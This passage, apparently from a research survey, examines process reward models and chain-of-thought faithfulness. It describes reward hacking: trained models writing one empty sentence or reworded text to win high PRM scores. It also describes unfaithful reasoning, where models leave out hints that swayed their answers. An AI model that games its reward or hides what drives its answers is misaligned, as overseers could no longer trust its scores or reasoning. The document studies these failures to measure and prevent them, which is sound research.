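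The Wasserstein distance measures this shift in length. Here it is roughly the average number of steps by which the lengths in one set would have to change to match those in another. The unfiltered training data were 0.2 steps from the test data. Filtering increased the distance to 3.1 steps for the generative PRM's data and to 0.5 steps for the data of the generative outcome model, whose filter compares only one verdict per solution. The generative PRM tended to gain less over a majority vote in fields where the shift was larger (a correlation of −0.625).

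This is plausible but not conclusive, because the correlation covers only 14 fields, and fields with long solutions may be harder for other reasons. When the researchers improved the labels and loosened the filter, it kept more solutions, but the distance hardly shrank and the PRM didn't improve. In mathematics, filtering actually brought the lengths closer to those in the test data, reducing the distance from 2.8 steps to 1.6.

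Zhang and colleagues' filter compares rollouts with a judge instead of comparing written checks with existing labels, but it could have a similar effect because it also requires agreement on an exact step. Anyone who uses such a filter can easily check this by comparing solution lengths before and after filtering.

### Labels from a proof checker

A formal proof checker can label steps without rollouts. Lean, a widely used one, is a programming language in which people or models write mathematical statements and proofs, and a small core program verifies every inference. The same proof always gets the same result, no matter who wrote it, so the labels are repeatable.

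But it can check only formal statements, and models usually write their solutions in ordinary language. Someone, or more often a model, has to translate each step, and the translation can change the label. Take the algebra solution from the beginning, whose third line has the wrong sign. A natural test for a step is whether it can be proved from what precedes it, but the translator must decide which statements to supply as premises:

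| Premises | Step 3: 5x = 6x + 14 | Step 4: −x = 14 | Step 5: x = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous line only | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| All previous lines | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Original equation only | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The middle row is the most likely to mislead, because step 3 contradicts step 2 and anything follows from a contradiction, so the checker would accept x = 1,000 as readily as x = 14. Each of the three translations would give the same labels every time, and all three locate the first error correctly, but their labels for the later steps differ.

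A translation can also misstate the problem itself. A numerator is a whole number, so a translator might tell Lean that x is a natural number. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 2/5 and 4/5 both equal 0. The equation x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 then holds for x = 4, where the left side is 4/5. The checker would correctly certify that 4 satisfies the formal equation, but 4 is not an answer to the original question.

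A prover's verdict is also hard to interpret when a step leaves a gap in the reasoning. In the proof that 3 divides n whenever it divides n², the student left out a theorem about primes. Lean's main mathematical library contains that theorem, so an automatic prover could supply it and the step would pass. That would show that the step is true, but not that the student had justified it. If the prover can't fill a gap, the step may still be sound. Labelling it wrong would repeat a flaw of rollout-based labelling, which can mark a sound step wrong because the model can't finish a hard problem.

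Proof checking therefore moves the difficult judgement from the proof to the translation. A person or a model still has to decide whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original step, and two readers may disagree about that too.

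## Do step rewards favour sound reasoning or plausible-looking steps?

Step rewards can favour either one, depending mostly on how hard a developer optimises for the scores. Choosing among finished solutions by their step scores usually helps. Training a model on the scores alone is riskier, and in some experiments the model ended up writing text that scored well but didn't solve the problem.

### The case for step rewards and the case against

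The argument for step rewards starts from a weakness of outcome supervision. A model that guesses an answer and checks that it fits gets the same reward as one that derives the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines such shortcuts on science benchmarks and conjectures that training on final answers encourages them, because guessing earns more reward than giving up. The paper suggests penalising the process as well, but leaves testing this in a training experiment to later work.

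Step rewards are meant to go to reasoning that a person has endorsed. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* describes the hope that the method will be "more performant and more aligned" than outcome supervision, but notes that it was unknown how far the results would extend beyond mathematics. Uesato and colleagues argue that an assistant rewarded for a user's overall satisfaction has a reason to manipulate the user into wanting things that are easy to provide. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, later changes in the user's wishes bring that action no extra reward.

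Step rewards may favour plausible-looking steps because they come from a process reward model (PRM) rather than a person, and a PRM gives high scores to whatever looks right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model rewarded this way may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. More generally, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), argues that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence, such as a known answer or a program that runs.

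Both arguments can be right. A judge may be accurate on nearly all the steps that models ordinarily write, but wrong about the unusual steps that a model learns to produce once it is rewarded for high scores.

### Reasoning errors behind right answers

Uesato and colleagues' 2022 experiment is the most direct early evidence that step feedback improves the reasoning itself, because human raters checked the reasoning as well as the answers. Its rates of faulty reasoning come from 200 solutions with correct answers from each model.

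The model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one. "Worked solutions" in the table are human-written solutions that the model learned to imitate. The researchers also count training on these solutions as process supervision.

| Trained on | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answers | Faulty step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
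| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Worked solutions, then outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Worked solutions, then PRM's scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

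When the two measures are combined, the method in the first row produced a right answer with no faulty steps on about 61% of problems, and the method in the last row did so on about 84%.

The table supports supervising the reasoning, but it provides little evidence for using human step labels in particular. A model trained without human step labels had the lowest rate of faulty reasoning, 3.4%. The difference between that and the 3.8% in the last row is far smaller than the disagreement between raters.

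The outcome reward model did so well because it had learned something close to step checking. Its training labels recorded only whether the final answer was right, yet its predictions matched human step labels on 85% of steps and outcome labels on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers, because in other fields bad behaviour may help produce a good result.

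Some of the faulty steps were also more garbled than illogical. One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated 6 masks a day, then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", and doubled the 6 to get 12. Raters reasonably marked this as an error, but step feedback that removes such sentences improves the writing more than the logic. Raters could also judge only the text, which may not match the computation that produced it.

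The experiment put only mild pressure on the reward models. The solving model generated candidates, learned to imitate the best ones, and repeated this for at most five rounds. The experiment did not test what happens when a model trains against a PRM for much longer.

### Why do more samples also find the judge's mistakes?

Suppose that one solution in 1,000 contains a false step that the PRM scores so highly that the solution outscores every sound one. A developer who samples 10 solutions and keeps the one with the highest score will pick such a solution about 1% of the time. With 1,000 samples, the figure is 63%. The PRM is just as accurate on an average solution in both cases, but the larger sample is more likely to include an overrated one.

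Real selection results show a milder version of this. Selection by step scores can stop improving as the number of samples grows, but it hasn't collapsed in these tests. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, selected solutions to MATH problems with several reward models. Going from 8 samples per problem to 128 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples from 73.8% to 90.2%. But the answer selected by an ordinary PRM built on Llama 3.1 8B was right 48.0% of the time with 8 samples and 47.6% with 128, and one built on a different model went from 54.2% to 54.6%. The PRMs failed to pick out the extra right answers. Both still beat majority voting, which got 44.8% with 128 samples, and the lead of Lightman and colleagues' PRM over majority voting kept growing with the number of samples.

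Unlike best-of-N, training changes which solutions the model writes. If each round of training doubles the odds of the overrated kind of solution, its share grows from one in 1,000 to about half of all solutions in ten rounds. A trick that would rarely appear among best-of-N samples can therefore become common after training.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tests models in small simulated worlds, concludes that this kind of exploitation is a structural consequence of optimising a proxy for the real goal. It adds that better ways of assigning credit to actions are unlikely to be enough to fix the problem.

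### Why DeepSeek-R1 had no process reward model

The Chinese company DeepSeek reached a similar view from practice. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of a well-known reasoning model and lists three problems with PRMs:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and labels from people are too expensive to collect at scale.
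- A model in training will inevitably exploit a learned PRM, and retraining the PRM to keep up costs computing power and complicates everything else.

DeepSeek instead used fixed rules that checked the final answer and the format. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), its first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy during training. So a developer can produce a strong problem solver without step rewards, but this accuracy doesn't measure how many right answers were reached through faulty steps.

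DeepSeek's passage on PRMs is short and gives no figures, so it is better read as an experienced team's report than as an experiment. DeepSeek says its failure with PRMs doesn't prove the approach can't work, and that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search. But it judged that their benefit in large-scale training didn't justify the extra computation.

The company did use learned reward models for general requests, where no rule could check the answer. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because it had found that using them for more steps could lead the model to exploit them.

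### Sums, products and minimums

A PRM gives one score per step, and the developer has to combine them. The choice of method matters because each one rewards a different kind of bad solution. For example, imagine that one solution has 20 sound steps, each scored 0.98. Another has four steps scored 0.98 and a doubtful one scored 0.75, and a third is a single harmless sentence, scored 0.99, that doesn't attempt the problem.

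| Rule | 20 sound steps | Five steps, one doubtful | One harmless sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 19.6 | 4.67 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Minimum | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Summing the step rewards favours extra steps, whether or not the solution needs them. Multiplying them penalises extra steps, a bias that Li and colleagues tried to correct, and here it ranks the long sound solution below the short doubtful one. Taking the minimum ranks those two sensibly, but both the product and the minimum rank the empty sentence first.

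This is a problem in training, where the model can learn to produce whatever scores highest, but it hardly matters in best-of-N, since a competent model rarely produces an empty answer.

*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) points out another limit of the product. It covers only the steps written so far and does not indicate whether an unfinished solution is likely to reach a correct answer.

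*Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the reward for a step as the logarithm of its estimated chance of being correct, so the sum of the rewards is the logarithm of the product of those chances. Each reward is zero or negative. For example, 20 steps at 0.98 add up to −0.40, and further steps cannot raise the total. Summing step rewards therefore encourages padding only when the added steps earn positive rewards.

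**Rewarding the weakest step.** Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame sums for much of the exploitation seen in training. In reinforcement learning, a step normally gets credit for its own reward plus all the rewards that come after it. One of their training examples has nine steps. The first three plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with mistakes:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
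|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Credit from the sum | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Credit from the weakest steps | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

With the sum, training makes the planning steps much more likely and the solution steps less likely, even the correct one at step 4, so the model learns to plan but never solve the problem.

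Cheng and colleagues reweight the scores before adding them, so that low scores count for more:

weighted score = score × e^(−score/T) / (sum of e^(−score/T) over all steps)

The example uses T = 1. As T approaches 0, only the weakest step's score counts. Every step up to and including the weakest receives that score, and later steps receive nothing. Even at T = 1, all nine steps lose credit, and step 5, the first wrong one, loses the most.

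Training with the sum collapsed almost at once, while the new rule matched training on checked answers in about 30% as many training steps. This is evidence that training on a PRM can work. The PRM was trained on PRM800K's human labels. The researchers report the gains on several benchmarks, but these test only final answers.

Cheng and colleagues also describe models that still exploited the reward, either by putting everything into one step or by writing no steps at all. Both are plausible ways to avoid a low minimum score, because a solution with fewer steps has fewer that could score low. The best model got 10% of its feedback from checked final answers and averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks.

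Answer checking can also fail. In some runs, the checker accepted long, highly repetitive solutions, and training collapsed within five updates.

**Conditional rewards.** *Linking Process to Outcome* proposes a different remedy. Its reward model estimates h, the chance that a step is the first to go wrong, given that every earlier step was right. The chance that the solution is still on track after step t is then

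S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). If h is 0.02 for four steps and 0.9 for the fifth, the rewards are about −0.02 four times and then −2.3, so nearly all the blame falls on the fifth step. S falls to 0.09.

This is still a product, but training ties it to the final result. The model learns to make S high at the end of a solution with a right answer. If the answer is wrong, it learns to make S low and to put the drop at the labelled first error. A long solution should no longer be penalised merely for its length, because the product has to match how often such solutions succeed.

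On MATH problems with 100 samples, a search guided by this model reached 64.1% accuracy, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary PRM. *Linking Process to Outcome* reports that in reinforcement learning, scores from other reward models kept rising while accuracy fell, whereas training on the conditional rewards did about as well as training on checked answers.

However, the method assumes that a solution with a right answer contains no errors, so it would count the algebra solution with the wrong sign as error-free. Conditional rewards make a PRM predict success more consistently, but they don't necessarily make it better at judging the argument. The labels in this case also came from the *Math-Shepherd* rollouts, so they include the errors that rollouts introduce. Because the step rewards add up to the logarithm of the model's own final estimate, a solution still gets a high reward if that estimate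 is wrongly high.

The method also treats errors as permanent. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) criticises existing PRMs for not modelling flexible moves between reasoning states, which presumably include making a mistake and then correcting it.

### Changing the style and keeping the logic

If a PRM rewards plausible text, rewording a solution should change its score. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested this on two open PRMs with 7 billion parameters each. One was the smaller PRM that Qwen's researchers had trained on filtered labels, and the other was from a developer called Skywork. They had GPT-4o alter solutions from ProcessBench, sometimes changing only the wording and sometimes breaking the logic. The average changes in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

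| Change | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question substituted | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording hardly affected the PRMs' scores, which is a good sign, but the results on logic were mixed. One test changed the question so that a man lived 8 miles from work instead of 3, while the solution still used 3. The Qwen PRM usually detected this kind of mismatch, but it often gave high scores to a solution paired with a completely unrelated question.

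Changing the numbers in a question lowered the Qwen PRM's score for the solution by 0.85, even though the solution was exactly as fluent as before. Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that current PRMs are "fluency detectors" rather than verifiers is therefore too strong for Qwen. The results for unrelated questions are also hard to interpret, because they write that Skywork reliably penalised them and Qwen largely didn't, while the averages above point slightly the other way.

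The results were much worse when the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems with PRM scores as the only reward.

During training with a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the model's average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded 3% or 4%. To find out what had improved, the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained model's solutions and 0.641 for the trained model's, but rephrasing reduced the latter to 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording.

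In the earlier test, rephrasing ordinary solutions barely lowered their scores. A PRM's scores can therefore depend little on style in the text it usually sees and still reward particular phrasings that a model finds during training. (The comparison is loose, because the earlier test used the larger Skywork PRM.) The other 57% of the gain survived rephrasing, but accuracy was too low for it to reflect much real progress in solving the problems.

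The Qwen PRM failed in a simpler way. The researchers scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Within 100 updates, the score reached 1.0, accuracy fell to zero, and the model answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so the PRM did not mark it down. This is the harmless sentence from the table of combining rules, which the model learned to produce without being instructed to exploit the reward.

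These runs were close to a worst case. A model this small almost never solves an AIME problem, so it had few sound solutions to learn from, and tricks were the easiest way to a higher score. Cheng and colleagues, who started with more capable models, got useful training from a score based on the weakest steps. Tiwari and colleagues' runs show that a respectable result on ProcessBench doesn't make a PRM safe to train against, but they leave open how often training would fail with a stronger model or with some answer checking mixed in, which the researchers recommend.

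### Do PRMs prefer familiar reasoning?

A PRM could also favour familiar kinds of sound reasoning over unusual ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues found in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* that the solutions PRMs select tend to share similar underlying reasoning patterns. They measured this with gradients, which describe how a model's parameters would change if it were trained on a given text.

This preference isn't necessarily a flaw, because correct solutions to a problem often resemble one another and a perfect judge might share it. The patterns also seem fairly general. When the researchers used a PRM trained on mathematics to choose among computer programs, one coding model's score on a standard test rose from 81.1% to 86.0%. With a PRM trained on code, it rose only to 84.2%. Since tests decided whether the programs worked, the mathematical PRM must have been responding to more than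 the look of a mathematics solution.

The preference for plausible-looking steps is more worrying in training than in best-of-N selection, where passing over an unusual proof loses only that proof. A model trained on the same scores will write fewer unusual proofs, including sound ones, so the PRM's developers will have fewer examples from which to discover the mistake.

### Checking the grader's objections

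DeepSeek trained a model on a learned judge of reasoning ten months after explaining why it had avoided PRMs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, wanted a model that could write proofs, which usually have no final answer for a rule to check. Their judge grades whole proofs instead of single steps, but it has to list the problems it finds, so the same question arises of whether those problems are real.

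Mathematicians first scored a sample of model-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a broadly correct one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The grader then learned to predict these scores, earning

score reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

Under this reward, if an expert gave a proof 0, the grader could earn full marks by predicting 0 and inventing a flaw to justify it. A developer could not detect the invented flaw from the scores alone.

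So the researchers added a second check, called meta-verification. Experts rated the grader's written analyses, and the researchers trained a second model on those ratings to judge whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. The grader's reward became the score reward multiplied by the second model's rating, with a further condition on format. The grader could now lose its whole reward for reporting a flaw that didn't exist, even if its score was right.

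The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in predicting scores. However, those quality ratings came from the second check, which the grader had been trained to satisfy. The rise could mean that the analyses improved or that the grader learned to exploit the second check's weaknesses.

**Rewarding honest self-criticism.** The model that writes the proofs also has to grade its own work. Leaving out the format condition, its reward is

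reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its self-criticism)

A worthless proof scores 0 if its author calls it perfect and 0.24 if its author accurately describes its flaws. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. Admitting a mistake always scores higher than hiding one that the grader will find, and fixing it scores higher still. But a proof with a hidden mistake that the grader misses gets the full score, so these incentives still depend on the grader catching mistakes.

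As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot, and the grader needed new training labels. Shao and colleagues automated these as follows:

1. The grader writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. The second check examines each analysis that reports a problem, several times over. The analysis stands if most of these examinations confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the lowest score, that becomes the proof's label. If none of the reported problems holds up, the label is 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or out of the data.

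This procedure replaced human labelling completely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure.

Repeated readings are good at catching errors that the grader sometimes notices. If each reading has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, at least one of 64 readings will almost certainly find it. If the chance is 1%, all 64 will miss it about half the time, and if the grader can't detect the flaw at all, more readings won't help. The second check doesn't catch missed errors either, because it only examines objections the grader has already raised.

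The results are still the best evidence here that optimising for a learned judge can produce sound arguments, because mathematicians graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 of the judge's readings. If the model had mainly learned to fool the judge, the mathematicians should have found many polished but broken proofs among those the judge scored highest.

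These results aren't due to training alone. For the hardest problems, the system also relied on large-scale selection. It started with 64 proofs, read each one 64 times, revised the best, and repeated this for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues don't compare expert grades for models trained with and without the second check. They do report that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without such a search, but they used their own grader for that comparison. Nie and colleagues' results suggest that looking for errors and checking them in separate steps helps even without training.

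DeepSeek's grader differs from the PRMs in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment in two ways that probably matter. DeepSeek kept training it as the proofs got better, so a trick that worked in one round could be labelled a failure in the next. It also gave low scores to text that didn't address the problem, which rules out the empty sentence that scored well with the Qwen PRM. The drawback is that someone has to keep retraining the grader, which DeepSeek had complained about in January 2025.

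## Can a step label show that reasoning is faithful?

A step label can show that a step is sound, but not that the model used the step to reach its answer. A sound derivation can be unfaithful, and a flawed one can be faithful. The algebra problem from the beginning, whose answer is 14, illustrates the four combinations:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The model solves the equation line by line and gets 14. | The model remembers 14 from its training data, then writes the same correct lines. |
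| Flawed | The model gets a sign wrong in step 3, drops a minus sign in step 5, and so gets 14. | The model remembers 14, then writes the same faulty lines. |

The two solutions in each row have identical text, so even an expert judge who sees only that text has to give both the same label. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reward models likewise can't distinguish genuine reasoning from a justification written afterwards, because they have no access to a model's internal computation.

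In practice, a model's written reasoning does not always match the computation that produces its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) reports that researchers have trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still give accurate answers.

### Can experts recognise unfaithful text?

A text can still contain clues. If the steps lead to 12 and the solution then ends with 14, the steps probably didn't determine the answer. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts look for such clues in reasoning by four models and label each chain of thought as faithful or unfaithful. The counts were:

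| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

By these labels, 23% of chains with right answers were unfaithful, and 48% of chains with wrong answers were faithful. The rows group chains by final answer, so the top row includes chains with a right answer but a faulty step.

The experts' kappas were between 0.81 and 0.97 after they had discussed their disagreements. But the experts couldn't observe the models' computation either, so their agreement isn't evidence that the labels are valid. More than half of the "unfaithful" labels were for gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps, which are mostly problems with soundness. The most common sign was a skipped step, which the model may or may not have worked out internally.

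Model judges usually matched the experts' labels better than experiments on the reasoning did. On logic questions answered by Llama 3.1, the best judge had an F1 of 77.7, while a test that cut the reasoning short had 48.6. The judge may be better at assessing faithfulness, but it could also have matched the experts because it read the same text and picked up the same clues. Cutting the reasoning short gives information about the model that neither the judge nor the experts had.

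Judges can also overlook missing reasoning. In *C2-Faith*, researchers deleted 70% of the middle steps from solutions, and three model judges still scored the solutions about 3 out of 4 for completeness on average.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can learn more by changing the prompt than by reading a single piece of reasoning. They add a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B, and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor in its reasoning, the reasoning has omitted something that affected the answer.

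In an influential early demonstration, Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that the wording of a prompt could bias a model's answers without the source of the bias appearing in its explanations, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025).

Results for later models depend on the hint and on where researchers look for a mention of it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced one of 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its thinking text but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint nowhere. Someone who labelled only the answer's explanation would have missed many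 hints that the thinking text disclosed.

Nwadike and colleagues report Zaman and Srivastava's objection that these tests treat an incomplete account as an unfaithful one. A model may use the steps it writes and also use a hint that it doesn't mention. Measured faithfulness can also rise substantially when researchers take more samples. If a model mentions the hint in a quarter of its solutions, there is a 90% chance that at least one of eight solutions will mention it. Such a mention shows that the model can report the hint, but a person who reads only one solution still has a 75% chance of not learning about it.

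Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 leading models of the time without planted hints, using pairs of opposite questions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. When they reversed the question, its reasoning was that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and it incorrectly answered no.

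A labeller who saw only the first response could mark every step right, but the response to the reversed question suggests that a preference for "no" contributed to the answers. Across 4,834 pairs, the share showing such a pattern ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

Rewording a question could also change which facts a model recalls, and so produce contradictory answers without any hidden preference. Arcuschin and colleagues found that in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, models kept their facts the same but switched arguments. Different recall can't explain those pairs, but it could explain many of the others.

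### Cutting and editing the steps

Researchers can also change the reasoning while keeping the question the same. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced several widely used versions of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In one, they took a model's reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut it off after each sentence, and asked the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after the full reasoning, the remaining sentences probably didn't determine it.

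The results varied by task. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. On the easiest science questions, the model scored 96% with or without written reasoning, so it had little need for the steps. Larger models also relied less on their written reasoning on most tasks, perhaps because they could solve more of the questions without it.

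In another test, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. One problem required 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model clearly used the altered step and calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the answer options, and the model chose 4.67%.

Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the extra computing time alone couldn't explain why reasoning helped. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which is some evidence against a hidden code in the phrasing.

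*LIFT* (2025) gives a formula that applies the cutting test to a single step:

dependence from step i = log P(answer | question, all steps) − log P(answer | question, steps before i)

Suppose a model gives 14 a probability of 0.95 after reading all five lines of the faulty algebra solution, and 0.10 after only the first two. The dependence from step 3 is log(0.95/0.10), or about 2.25. If the probability were already 0.93 after two lines, the dependence would be only 0.02. Step 3 is wrong in both cases, so it would get the same step label. But the formula covers step 3 and everything after it, so a high value doesn't prove that step 3 alone mattered.

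A low value doesn't prove that the account is unfaithful either. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning can still be faithful when the model writes it after settling on an answer. For example, a model might solve the equation internally before writing the first line, then write down the same steps it used.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models by starting their reasoning with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. A model counted as faithful if it stayed consistent from its reasoning to its answer, both with and without the flawed argument, and if adding that argument changed either its reasoning or its answer. The models failed in 49.7% of cases. They passed 24% of the time on code and 28% on mathematics, compared with 70% on legal decisions.

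Most failures were inconsistencies, such as a model continuing from the flawed argument and then giving the right answer without explaining the change. This is a problem for anyone who reads the text, but it is weaker evidence about how a model uses steps it wrote itself. The definition is also strict. A model fails even if it explicitly rejects the flawed argument and returns to its original conclusion, because the insertion has changed neither its reasoning nor its answer.

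Removing a step from the text doesn't remove the model's knowledge of its content. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) therefore describes retraining a model to forget the content of a step, then prompting it for the answer without any written reasoning. A changed answer suggests that the model had relied on that content, but an unchanged answer is inconclusive, so the test gives only a lower bound on faithfulness.

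### Looking inside the model

All of these tests judge a model by its answers. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that tests based only on output measure a model's self-consistency. If so, a verdict of "faithful" is provisional, because the next edit might reveal an inconsistency.

A more direct approach is to examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer using activations from before the model writes any reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues found that their probes could partly detect a model's bias towards yes or no at that stage.

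*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares the content of the model's internal states with the written text as the reasoning proceeds. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines internal measurements with deliberate corruption of individual steps. This is useful because a probe can find information that the model never uses, while corrupting a step tests whether that step affects the prediction.

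No method has become the standard for checking the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available measures rest on different assumptions, so their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

### Do step rewards make reasoning more faithful?

Process supervision rewards a model for writing a chain of thought that humans endorse, whether or not the model used the steps to reach its answer. Lightman and colleagues' description of it as rewarding a model for "following a human-endorsed chain-of-thought" is therefore imprecise.

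Training on step labels could still affect faithfulness indirectly. If a model must write down intermediate results to solve a problem, rewarding better steps may also improve the computation that depends on them. But the same reward may improve only the text when the model can solve the problem without writing those results down.

Few studies have measured this directly. The closest is a comparison by Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, who trained models to answer questions about supplied documents and arguments. Some models earned rewards only for their answers, while others also earned rewards from a PRM trained on step labels. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, then scored how faithful the steps were:

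| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Answer rewards only | Answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 68.2 | 64.8 | 74.1 |
| 4 billion | 74.3 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| 8 billion | 78.4 | 77.5 | 79.8 |

Step rewards raised the faithfulness score at every model size, and the models' answers also improved. But Pham and colleagues call a step "faithful" when the supplied text supports it. They distinguish this from whether the step reflects the model's own computation, which their experiment doesn't measure. The PRM's training labels also came partly from a model in the same family as the scorer, so the two may share some preferences.

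Other work on rewards for supported steps has the same limitation. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) penalised unsupported steps and reported more faithful reasoning and fewer fabricated claims. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a model that received a similar reward from the start of training learned to exploit it and ended with less accurate answers.

The evidence on training with answer rewards alone is better. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning at many points and measured how much the model's probability for the final answer changed. The answer's dependence on the reasoning fell during training on 19 of 40 kinds of puzzle and problem. On tasks where the reasoning ended up unimportant to the answer and too vague for another model to follow, training without any written reasoning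 gave similar accuracy.

Yu and colleagues then took eight tasks where the answers depended very little on the reasoning, and trained the model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning before training it on answer rewards. With 64 examples to imitate, dependence reached about 0.4 by the end of training, compared with about 0.05 without them. Uesato and colleagues counted imitation of worked solutions as process supervision, so in that broad sense process supervision did make the answers depend more on the reasoning. This result isn't evidence about PRMs, because nobody labelled or rewarded individual steps.

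The effect of answer rewards also depends on the measure. Han and colleagues scored the faithfulness of two models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. One model's score fell from 60.1% to 46.3%, and the other's fell from 61.4% to 50.9%.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, instead found early gains in monitorability. They used planted hints and had another model judge from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their score is the share of influenced answers that this model correctly identifies, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies. Training on mathematics raised the score by 0.11 in the first 300 updates, but it then fell by 0.04. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more predictable responses and greater attention to the prompt, not to a stronger reliance on the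 reasoning. This helps explain how their score could rise while the dependence that Yu and colleagues measured fell.

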